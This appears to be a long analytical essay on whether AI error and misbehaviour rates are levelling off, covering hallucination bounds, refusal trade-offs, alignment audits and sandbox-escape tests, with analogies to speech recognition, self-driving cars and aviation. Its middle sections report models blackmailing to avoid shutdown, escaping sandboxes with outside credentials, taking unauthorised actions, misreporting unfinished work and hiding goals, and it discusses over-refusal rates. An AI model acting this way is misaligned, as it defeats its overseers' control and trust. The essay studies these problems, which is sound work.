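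Some quiz questions get easier with a better model. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, reliably counts letters. Arbitrary facts don't get easier in this way, because nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. For these facts, the bound depends on the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the total number of training examples. By the Good-Turing estimate, this is roughly the chance that the next example will involve a fact the model has never seen. A calibrated model still states such facts about as often as real text does, but it has to guess, and 364 of the 365 possible birthdays are wrong.

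With N training examples and at least |E| wrong answers to each question, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of a billion examples are birthdays that appear only once, a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18.9% of the time, which is 20% minus corrections of about 1.1 percentage points. With a million examples, the minimum is only 7.7%. The paper also shows that some calibrated method achieves an error rate of about 20%, so with enough data the bound is close to exact.

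### What the bound assumes

The theorem describes an idealised case in which each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and there is only one way to write it. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users ask the same mix of questions as the text contains. Kalai and colleagues point out that errors in the training text, or several ways of stating a fact, would probably lead to more false statements. But if facts are related, a model may be able to infer one it has never seen.

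*Innovation* (2026) explains that in Kalai and Vempala's original framework, a fact is a statement that the source documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it said something true that is absent from Wikipedia, so the number in the theorem does not measure how often a chatbot misleads its users.

Most importantly, the bound requires calibration, and a model that outputs "I don't know" often enough is not calibrated in this sense. Suppose that in the training text, a question is followed by an answer 90% of the time and by "I don't know" 10% of the time. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it gives that response a probability of 100% instead of 10%, so δ is 0.9. With a singleton rate of 20%, the right-hand side of the formula is then negative, so the bound doesn't rule out an error rate of zero.

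Such a model would be useless, but Kalai and colleagues describe a slightly better one, which combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and gives the answer "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors. The bound therefore applies to base models that imitate text well, and further training can teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

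Many current errors may lie above this floor. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is recall, because models fail to retrieve facts they have stored. It tests models on the same facts in different ways, sometimes supplying the full source text and sometimes only enough context to make the question clear. If a model can complete a fact in its original context but cannot answer a plain question about it, the model has stored the fact but failed to recall it. Better recall could remove such errors even if the training data and the singleton rate stayed the same.

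### Why guessing pays

Even after further training, models guess too often, and Kalai and colleagues blame how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of scoring. The tenth, WildBench, rates answers on a scale, but an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

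Two models might each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets four of them right. The guessing model has higher accuracy, 64% to 60%, although it has made 36 false statements and the abstaining model has made none. If each wrong answer loses a point, the abstaining model scores higher, 60 to 28.

The paper recommends stating such a penalty in the instructions. The instructions would name a confidence level t, award one point for a right answer and nothing for an abstention, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

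p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t)

points for giving it, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. At a t of 0.5 the penalty is one point, at 0.75 it is three, and at 0.9 it is nine. Because the model knows the penalty, it can adjust, and a single model could be the best at every level. If testers kept the penalty to themselves, a cautious model would win under some penalties and a bold one under others.

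Kalai and colleagues propose using this scoring in the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on, such as the programming test SWE-bench. They argue that an extra hallucination test would have little influence if all the other benchmarks still rewarded guessing. They did not test whether models trained under the new scoring would make fewer false statements.

The choice of score can affect whether Claude Mythos 5.1 looks better than Mythos 5. On factual questions without tools, it abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. An accuracy score would have shown an improvement, but the net score that Anthropic reports was slightly lower than for Mythos 5, within the margin of error. The newer model seems to guess more often without being clearly better at abstaining when its answer would be wrong.

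### One cut-off, two refusal errors

Refusals involve a similar choice, between complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The calculation with two bell curves, already used for SecureBio's results, shows what each choice costs. Suppose that harmless requests form a bell curve around 0 on the scale of apparent danger and harmful ones a bell curve around d, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that the model refuses everything above a cut-off, c. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then

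false refusals = 1 − Φ(c)

harmful compliance = Φ(c − d)

When the curves are three standard deviations apart, a cut-off halfway between them, at 1.5, makes the model comply with 6.7% of harmful requests and refuse 6.7% of harmless ones. The developer can reduce harmful compliance to 0.13% by moving the cut-off down to 0, but the model will then refuse half of all harmless requests. If the curves are six standard deviations apart, a cut-off halfway between them reduces both error rates to 0.13%.

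| Distance between the curves | Each error with the cut-off in the middle | False refusals if harmful compliance is held at 0.13% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7% | 50% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| 6 | 0.13% | 0.13% |

A strict cut-off causes more false refusals than the percentages suggest, because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. Among a million requests, moving the cut-off from 1.5 to 0 at a distance of three prevents about 65 harmful answers and causes about 433,000 more false refusals, or 6,600 for each harmful answer prevented. A developer might accept that for requests about biological weapons but not for medical questions. Moving the cut-off doesn't make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. That requires a greater distance between the curves, which would allow both errors to fall.

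### Which way the refusal errors have moved

XSTest was an early test of false refusals, and OR-Bench, from 2024, is a much larger set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Developers now use their own tests. Anthropic reported tests for both errors in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and by February 2026 it had added experimental sets of harder requests of both kinds.

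If a developer publishes both error rates for the same model, anyone can estimate the distance between the curves. The calculation converts each error rate into the number of standard deviations from the mean that would leave that share of the curve in the tail, then adds the two numbers. The table gives this distance for four pairs of models. Distances are comparable only within a pair, because each pair was tested on different requests.

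| Test | Model | Harmful requests handled badly | Harmless requests refused | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas, one benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% | 3.3 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% | 4.0 |
| Anthropic, single requests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.73% | 0.71% | 4.9 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 2.16% | 0.06% | 5.3 |
| OpenAI, biology, without filters | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 1.1% | 3.9 |
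| | GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 2.2% | 4.9 |
| SecureBio, biology, with filters | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.8% | 1.0% | 2.7 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 17.1% | 4.7% | 2.6 |

The Anthropic figures come from *Section 8*, an online summary of the company's results for Mythos Preview. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, bad responses to harmful requests tripled, while false refusals fell by a factor of about 12. Most of this change came from moving the cut-off towards helpfulness. But the distance also seems to have grown a little. If it had stayed at Opus 4.6's 4.9, a cut-off that gave 0.06% false refusals would have let through 4.9% of harmful requests, more than twice Mythos Preview's actual rate. This estimate depends on a rate of just six refusals per 10,000 harmless requests, and it assumes that requests follow a bell curve even far out in the tails.

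Almost all of the increase in bad responses from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, where the failure rate rose from under 5% to over 25%. A single cut-off for all subjects would not produce this pattern, so bad responses and false refusals probably don't trade off very closely. The increase looks more like a change in how the model treats drugs, which Anthropic might be able to correct without causing more false refusals on other subjects.

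OpenAI's biology tests give the clearest evidence that models are getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Making GPT-5.6 Sol strict enough to comply with harmful requests as rarely as Astra does would have raised its false refusals to about 16%. SecureBio's results show no such improvement, but both sets of results can be right because the two organisations used different requests and tested different layers of protection.

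OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, over a wider range of subjects, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. The natural explanation for both improvements is that Astra is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. However, the comparison somewhat favours Astra, because OpenAI again built the test around conversations that existing models had handled badly.

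Anthropic's later models have neither improved nor worsened steadily. Anthropic found that, on cybersecurity requests in its programming tool Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Safety instructions on Anthropic's website improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. False refusals are now so rare in Anthropic's standard tests that further improvement would be hard to measure, while compliance with harmful requests has recently risen slightly.

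A developer can also move the cut-off quickly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version of the model, with its external biology filters off, rarely refused requests for help evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI on October 30, received an updated version on November 6, and found that it refused every such request. With the full safeguards on, the model had refused them throughout. A score that goes from nearly the worst possible to the best possible in a week cannot be read as part of a smooth learning curve. To know whether the model had become better at recognising dangerous requests, SecureBio would also need the share of similar but harmless requests that each version refused.

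Developers can reduce the trade-off by using information from outside the request. OpenAI trained Astra to apply a stricter cut-off to users its systems flag as potentially high-risk. Suppose that flagged users send 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, and that the curves are three standard deviations apart. With a cut-off of 1.5 for everyone, harmful compliance and false refusals are both 6.7%. Lowering the cut-off to 0 for flagged users reduces harmful compliance to 0.8% and raises false refusals to 7.1%. The gain would shrink if malicious users learned to avoid being flagged, for example by opening new accounts.

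## Are misbehaviour rates in simulated tasks levelling off?

Testers can count false answers and refusals one reply at a time, but an agent that works for hours with tools can also do harm through its actions, for example by deleting files or using a password that nobody gave it. Testers look for such actions in simulated tasks, where misbehaviour rates fell steeply in 2025. The results from 2026 are mixed, and developers have changed the tests too often for anyone to tell from them whether the decline is ending.

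### How an audit produces a rate

Most of the evidence comes from automated audits, in which one model tries to get the target model to misbehave and another judges the transcript. In Petri, the auditing model can roll the conversation back and try another approach, often after the target has refused or recognised that it is being tested. One session can therefore contain several branches.

The error rate depends on how testers count these branches. Suppose each session has five branches, and a model has an independent 5% chance of misbehaving in each. A tester who looks only at the last branch will report 5%, while one who counts a session as a failure if the model misbehaves in any branch will report about 23%.

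The number of sessions limits how rare a misbehaviour an audit can detect. Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions on about 1,150 scenarios to audit Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the company's results. By the rule of three, a kind of misbehaviour that appeared in none of the sessions could still occur in about 0.13% of similar ones, or more if two sessions on the same scenario tend to end alike.

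### The fall in 2025

Leike's *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, compares Anthropic's models by their audit results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which came out in May. Opus 4.5, released in November, was better aligned still. Leike adds that OpenAI's and Google's models also became more aligned at about that time, and that GPT-5.2 was as well aligned as Opus 4.5.

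These gains followed a worrying start to the year, when early versions of Opus 4 showed record rates of deception. Anthropic removed most of the deception before release, and Leike wrote an internal memo about the problem. The fear was that more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, would produce models with aims of their own. Leike now thinks simple countermeasures work well. Anthropic added some training examples and prompts aimed at "agentic misalignment", where a model acts against the people it works for, for example by blackmailing them to avoid being shut down. Leike writes that from Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the rate of such behaviour "went to essentially 0 and has been there ever since".

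At the time, "ever since" meant about four months. The result also covers only the scenarios Anthropic was using then. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies with new scenarios, in which a model might protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human coworker. It ran them on models from six developers, including Opus 4.5. A near-zero rate on the older scenarios is weak evidence of how models behave in the new ones.

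### Mixed results in 2026

The steady decline does not continue in Anthropic's later reports, where both Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 did worse than some earlier Claude models. In September, Anthropic's audit found Mythos 5.1 better than both but slightly worse than Opus 5, released in July. Mythos 5.1 went along with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and was more willing to believe users who claimed authorisation without proof. According to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic said in November that Mythos 5.2 matched or outperformed its recent models on most alignment measures.

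Part of this movement comes from comparing different product lines, since a small model released after a large one may misbehave more even if alignment methods haven't got worse. Rankings also don't show how large the differences between models are, so nobody can fit a curve to them.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models have roughly the same alignment scores as GPT-6 Astra, but this is weak evidence that misbehaviour rates are levelling off, because the models came out only two months after Astra.

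The tests changed during the year. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the audited models real computer tools inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists sections in the November report on Mythos 5.2 about sandbox escapes and publishing harmful content to public software collections. The September report on Mythos 5.1 has neither. Some older scales can show little further improvement. Mythos Preview had already scored 10.0 on Anthropic's ten-point scale for safety in coding tasks.

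New tests may make progress look faster than it is. Developers tend to write a test after a model has misbehaved in some new way, so the misbehaviour rate on that test is usually high at first. They then train against that behaviour, and the rate falls. A chart of each test would show a steep fall followed by a flat stretch, even if new kinds of misbehaviour kept appearing as often as before.

Comparisons within one report are more reliable, because a developer can run old and new models on the same scenarios with the same judge. But they cover short periods. Leike's covers six months, and the sandbox results from November go back only to Mythos 5, which came out after April 2026. A developer that wanted a series of a year or more would have to rerun its older models every time it changed the test, or keep using some of the old scenarios and an old judge alongside the new ones.

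### Three points in a sandbox

The November sandbox results are the clearest numerical series. Anthropic counted how often a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox used credentials or files from outside it. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than 1,800 scenarios. The table assumes exactly 1,800 independent scenarios for each model.

| Model | Used outside material | Approximate number of scenarios | 95% margin of error (percentage points) |
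|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 702 | ±2.3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 92 | ±1.0 |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 59 | ±0.8 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 56 | ±0.8 |

Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 differ by about three or four scenarios. The standard error of the difference between their rates is

√(0.033 × 0.967 / 1,800 + 0.031 × 0.969 / 1,800) ≈ 0.0059

or 0.59 percentage points, so a difference of 0.2 points is only a third of a standard error. Mythos 5.2 could really be anywhere from 0.9 points worse to 1.3 points better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 points, Anthropic would need about 120,000 scenarios per model. The test is large enough to separate Sonnet 5.5 from Opus 5.5, whose rates are 2.7 standard errors apart.

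The third point does rule out the forecast that the rate would keep falling by a factor of 12, as it did from Mythos 5 to Opus 5.5. If it had, Mythos 5.2 would have used outside material in about five scenarios instead of 56.

These three results cannot show that there is a floor near 3%. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 came out only seven weeks apart. If the rate were halving every year, it would drop from 3.3% to 3.0% in that time, which fits the result well. Even halving every three months would give 2.3%, which the margins of error do not clearly rule out. The formula with a floor also has three constants, so it can fit the three points exactly, leaving no data to test it.

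The first data point may be misleading too. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of recklessness and related behaviour. A series that begins with an unusually bad model will fall steeply when a more typical one follows. A longer series that included Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8 might show a much smaller improvement over the year.

A related test, described in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), includes one more model in the sequence. Anthropic gives each model routine tasks in a weakened sandbox, with something outside it that would help the model finish. Every model faces the same 1,700 or so scenarios, which cover 26 kinds of sandbox and include pressures such as deadlines. The strictest measure is "misaligned use", which means using outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows.

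Mythos 5 misbehaved in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. For Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models, the rates were between 0.6% and 1.6%. Within the Mythos line, the rate halved and then fell about eightfold or more, so improvement sped up on this measure. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic is not sure why the newer models do better, though it suspects that training on respecting boundaries helped.

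The newest models still reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Whether that is a failure depends on where the model is used. Looking at what is accessible outside the sandbox may be harmless in a test environment, but in a hospital's computer system it could expose private records even before the model used anything it found.

Faisal reports that removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate of reaching outside by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of six models. Removing deadlines and warnings changed the rate by at most six points. A developer who rewrote the authority or search instructions between two reports could easily change the rate more than a new model would.

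Clear rules also reduced misbehaviour without retraining. Anthropic told the models what kind of sandbox they were in, listed six rules, gave them a tool for reporting weaknesses and checked their commands before they ran. With all these measures, misaligned use by Mythos 5 fell from 25.8% to 0.1%, and the other five models showed none. Any floor in the first set of results would therefore apply only to models used without these measures. The gain in ordinary use may be smaller, because Anthropic used Siren to tune the command checks as well as to test them.

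### Why published incidents give no rate

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune. The cases show that the agents do misbehave in real use, including in ways that testers might not have thought of. But nobody can calculate the rate from them without knowing how many sessions OpenAI searched and how many failures it missed or chose not to publish. Nineteen cases in a million sessions would be one in 53,000, while 19 in a billion would be one in 53 million.

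The dates are no better as evidence of a trend. Most of the cases come from May or June. The agents may have improved after that, but OpenAI may also have searched those months more thoroughly, or may still have been investigating later cases in October.

An incident rate can be misleading even when the number of transcripts searched is known. Anthropic's first search for break-ins to outside systems found three in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. The wider search found four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, mainly because the wider search included huge numbers of transcripts in which a model had no opportunity to break into anything. A useful rate would be the number of incidents divided by the number of runs in which a model could have reached the internet and had a reason to.

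The UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 comes closer to that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%), it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. This rate comes from an unusual task and an unusually reckless model, so it doesn't estimate the rate in everyday use either.

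Anthropic reports that in everyday use inside the company, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses by the model). An agent may need hundreds of completions for one task. If a task took 500, and each had an independent 0.01% chance of such behaviour, it would occur in about 5% of tasks. The real share could be much lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit and the cases may cluster in a few tasks.

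Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low for Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, but as low for Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. It gave Mythos 5.1 the higher risk rating even though that model had done better than Mythos 5 in the audit.

### What the falling rates are evidence for

Leike and Barak both expect the decline in measured misbehaviour to reflect real improvement. Besides the evidence Leike cites, Barak notes that researchers have seen little sign of models scheming or colluding, which lets developers use one model to monitor another.

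In the discussion of his post, Barak described four ways observed and actual alignment might relate. In the first, which he considers most likely, tests miss some misbehaviour but the gap is limited. In the second, as a commenter read it, testers detect that something has gone wrong. In the third, future models develop long-term goals of their own and are clever enough to conceal them. In the fourth, current models already have such goals and are hiding them.

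Measured error rates would fall in all of these scenarios except the second. The decline is good evidence against visible deterioration, but it cannot by itself distinguish Barak's preferred scenario from the two with hidden goals. One critic objected that developers keep training against whatever misbehaviour they can see, so a model will end up looking aligned whether or not it is. Barak replied that monitoring and tests are imperfect but not useless, and that people's experience in ordinary use is consistent with the results.

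Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disputes that last point. It is based mostly on one researcher's work with Opus 4.5, the best Claude model in Leike's comparison, and Opus 4.6. On long, difficult tasks, the models often left out the harder parts, reported the work as finished and played down problems. When asked to reproduce and extend a published experiment, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without saying so. It usually admitted this when asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions.

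These are impressions, with no count of tasks, and the post acknowledges that its author gives models unusually hard work. They still bear on the audits, because AI reviewers often missed cheating unless told what kind to look for, and runs that cheated could look better than honest ones. A judge model in an audit could make the same mistake.

In its post, Redwood Research gives a 70% chance that the problem will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like the author's, and a 45% chance that it will almost disappear. It expects similar behaviour to persist where even experts struggle to check the result. If so, misbehaviour rates would fall on tasks that testers can score but might stay flat on those they cannot. The later honesty results fit this forecast only partly, because Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims of finished work but GPT-6.2 left more obstacles unmentioned.

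Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, accepts that most current models are fairly well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger argues that developers have so far faced only the easy version of the problem, because people could read a transcript and see what was wrong. Once a model does things people cannot follow, developers lose the correct answers they need for training and testing. Hubinger is most worried about training models to pursue real-world goals over long periods, for example by running a business. This could reward gathering resources and power, and a model with goals of its own would have a reason to behave well until training ended. In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20% to 25%, and later wrote that developers had not yet done enough of this training to find out whether it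 would be.

Leike agrees about the limit, and in *Alignment is not solved* he calls present work alignment "on easy mode" because the models are not really superhuman and people can still understand what they produce. Once that changes, he expects developers to be improving a score that they cannot inspect and do not fully trust. That point may be getting closer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Few people could check the physics, although a computer can check the formal proof.

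If Hubinger is right, extending the present curve would give the wrong answer however precise the data were, because the cause of the errors would change. A commenter on Barak's post described one way this could happen. Scheming might require four things at once: resistance to correction, misaligned goals, the ability to evade safeguards and a correct understanding of the model's own situation. Suppose that the first three each have a 10% chance, the fourth has a 1% chance, and all are independent. Scheming would then occur in 0.001% of cases. If the first three rose to 90%, the rate would grow more than 700-fold but still be only 0.7%. If the fourth then rose to 50%, the rate would reach 36%. Barak was not sure that scheming can be divided up in this way, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does list the possibility of a sudden change in models' tendencies with scale among the limitations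 of its assessment.

Researchers can test the audits before that point by building "model organisms", models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Because they know what is wrong with such a model, they can measure how often an audit finds it. If audits detected the planted fault in eight of ten models but in only three of ten more capable ones, a falling audit score would be becoming weaker evidence of improvement. Hubinger wants some of these models to be trained on long-term goals, so that developers can study the problem before it appears in a product.

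## What happened in other technologies when improvement slowed?

Nobody knows yet how the fall in alignment error rates will end, but engineers in older fields faced the same uncertainty. In some of those fields, it is now clear why progress slowed and whether anyone could have known the reason at the time.

### Speech recognition

A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text. Its usual error measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words it adds, leaves out or gets wrong, divided by the number of words spoken. An accuracy of 80% corresponds roughly to an error rate of 20%.

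In 2010, the writer Robert Fortner declared speech recognition dead in an essay. He wrote that accuracy had topped out at 80% in 2001, while people reached up to 98%, and that more data and computing power made no difference. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had checked again in 2006 and found no change. The programmer Jeff Atwood agreed in Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, after asking a phone for "balloon boy" and getting results for "blue boy". But his post also describes a man who read a poem to his computer in 2004 and got back nonsense. When the man tried again in 2008, after training the software on his voice for five minutes, it got all but two words right.

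Roberto Pieraccini, an executive at a speech technology company, replied to Fortner in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* that an accuracy figure means little without context. He said systems tuned for a particular job got more than 90% right on average. He also thought that someone at a university would eventually find a better method.

Before 2010, the leading speech recognition systems used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of hidden states, and Gaussian mixtures, which estimate how well a sound fits each state. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* describes how neural networks replaced the Gaussian mixtures and cut errors significantly, following work at the University of Toronto and Microsoft. Developers could keep much of the rest of the system. Fortner may well have been right that further work on the existing methods was achieving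 little, but the limit came from one component that could be replaced.

The best-documented progress in speech recognition is on Switchboard, a benchmark of telephone calls between strangers. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports that the error rate fell within a few years from 14% to 8.0%, then 6.6%, then 5.8%. Microsoft achieved the 5.8% and concluded in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) that its system had reached human level. IBM disagreed that human level had been reached, although its own system did slightly better than Microsoft's.

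| Word error rate | Switchboard (strangers) | CallHome (friends and family) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's estimate for people | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's best human transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |

The human error rate that these systems were meant to match was uncertain, partly because Microsoft and IBM measured it differently. Microsoft added the recordings to a contractor's normal weekly workload without comment. IBM's transcribers knew the rules for this kind of transcript and listened to each recording three or four times, and a senior colleague then checked their work. On CallHome, IBM's system had a lower error rate than Microsoft's human standard but made about 50% more errors than IBM's own transcriber. Earlier papers had cited a human rate of 4%, which Xiong and colleagues could trace only to a "personal communication".

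Part of the error at the next apparent floor was in the test, as with the mislabelled pictures in CIFAR-10. In *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021) reached 4.3% and described this as practically the limit of the benchmark. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) had a linguist correct the reference transcripts and changed some scoring rules. This lowered the same IBM system's error rate to 2.3%, with about 70% of the drop coming from the corrected transcripts. Most of the corrections rejoined contractions, such as "I'm", that a script had split into two words.

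Even a true human-level score on Switchboard would not have meant that computers could understand speech in general. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) points out that the benchmark's recordings are of native speakers, mostly American, with little background noise and a separate microphone for each person. Accents remained difficult for the software, and noise reduced its accuracy more than people's. A 5% word error rate would still put at least one error in 64% of 20-word sentences, if errors were independent.

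### Driverless cars and the price of a nine

Engineers often describe reliability in "nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, calls progress in driverless cars a "march of nines" in which each nine takes the same amount of work. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he recalls a faultless demonstration ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014, but Waymo still had few cars on the road more than a decade later.

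If w is the work that one nine takes, Karpathy's rule gives the error rate after a total amount of work W as

e(W) = 10^(−W/w)

This is an exponential fall in the error rate towards zero. The Technium's *The March of Nines* mentions a harsher rule, which some technologists believe, that each extra nine of reliability takes ten times as much work as the one before.

| Reliability | Total work if every nine costs the same | Total work if each nine costs ten times the last |
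|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 2 | 11 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 111 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1,111 |
| 99.9999% | 6 | 111,111 |

Under the harsher rule, the error rate is roughly proportional to 1/W, a power law with an exponent of 1. For the command and control system, the debugging record was harsher still: another tenfold gain would have taken about 80 times as much testing. The choice of rule therefore matters far more than the starting error rate, but neither rule comes with data. Karpathy was not sure whether his team at Tesla had gained two nines or three in five years. He believes that remote human helpers contribute to the reliability of today's driverless cars, and The Technium expresses the same view. If so, it is harder to tell how many nines the software has reached alone.

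Patel doubted that AI models would need as long as self-driving cars did. He argued that much of the decade spent on those cars went into basic perception and common sense, which current models already have. Karpathy was only partly persuaded, because language models still make many mistakes, but he agreed that software is much easier to change than anything physical.

Waymo's crash record is the best available measure of how much its driverless cars have improved. Waymo (2026) compares them with human drivers in the same areas over 270 million miles, through June 2026. Earlier releases, including Waymo's analysis of 170 million miles and its June 2026 update, made the same comparison over shorter distances. For mid-2025, eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) reports a neurosurgeon's analysis of the company's data.

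| Miles covered | Fewer crashes with any injury | Fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100 million | 80% | 91% |
| 170 million | 82% | 92% |
| 220 million | 82% | 94% |
| 270 million | 82% | 95% |

Waymo says the 82% reduction corresponds to 841 fewer injury crashes. That implies human drivers would have had about 1,026 such crashes, while Waymo's cars had about 185, or one every 1.5 million miles. In Karpathy's terms, the cars are about three quarters of a nine better than people. The reduction for serious injuries is larger, at 95%, but it implies that Waymo's cars had only about three such crashes, so one more would lower it to 93%.

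The figures in the middle column have levelled off. Each covers all the miles driven so far, which could hide a small recent change but not a large one. If the human crash rate stayed about the same, the reduction over the latest 100 million miles must have been between 80% and 84%. The driving software may still be improving. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, and no software can prevent every collision in which somebody else drives into a waiting car, so there may be a limit to how far better driving can reduce the count. The company has also been adding new areas, which can offset improvement in the old ones.

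Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varies widely by city. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026). If Waymo drove a growing share of its miles in places like San Francisco, its average could stay flat or get worse even while its cars improved everywhere.

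Waymo's cars failed on freeways in a way that the injury statistics had not revealed. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company issued two safety recalls within days (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. The cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

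Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). At least eight more incidents occurred between October 1 and November 6, when Waymo updated its software to keep cars away from closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three cars entered lanes marked off with cones a few days later. A car that enters an empty construction zone injures nobody and does not affect the injury rate, so regulators had to find the problem by looking at individual incidents.

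### Commercial aviation

Aviation has a much longer record. Barak cites a hundredfold fall in fatalities per passenger-kilometre over 50 years, equivalent to a steady fall of about 9% a year.

The aviation accident rate fell unevenly, and by the 1990s it had changed little for some years while air traffic kept growing. Safety officials warned that if the rate stayed flat, the growth in flights alone would make major crashes much more frequent. In the terms used for AI, the required error rate was falling because the number of uses was rising.

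The US government responded with a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. Regulators, manufacturers, airlines and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studied past accidents and chose the measures that would prevent the most deaths. According to the Federal Aviation Administration, the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The agency credits the team's work together with new aircraft and regulations, so the contribution of each is unclear. Fatal crashes were already rare, so any percentage change over a single decade is imprecise.

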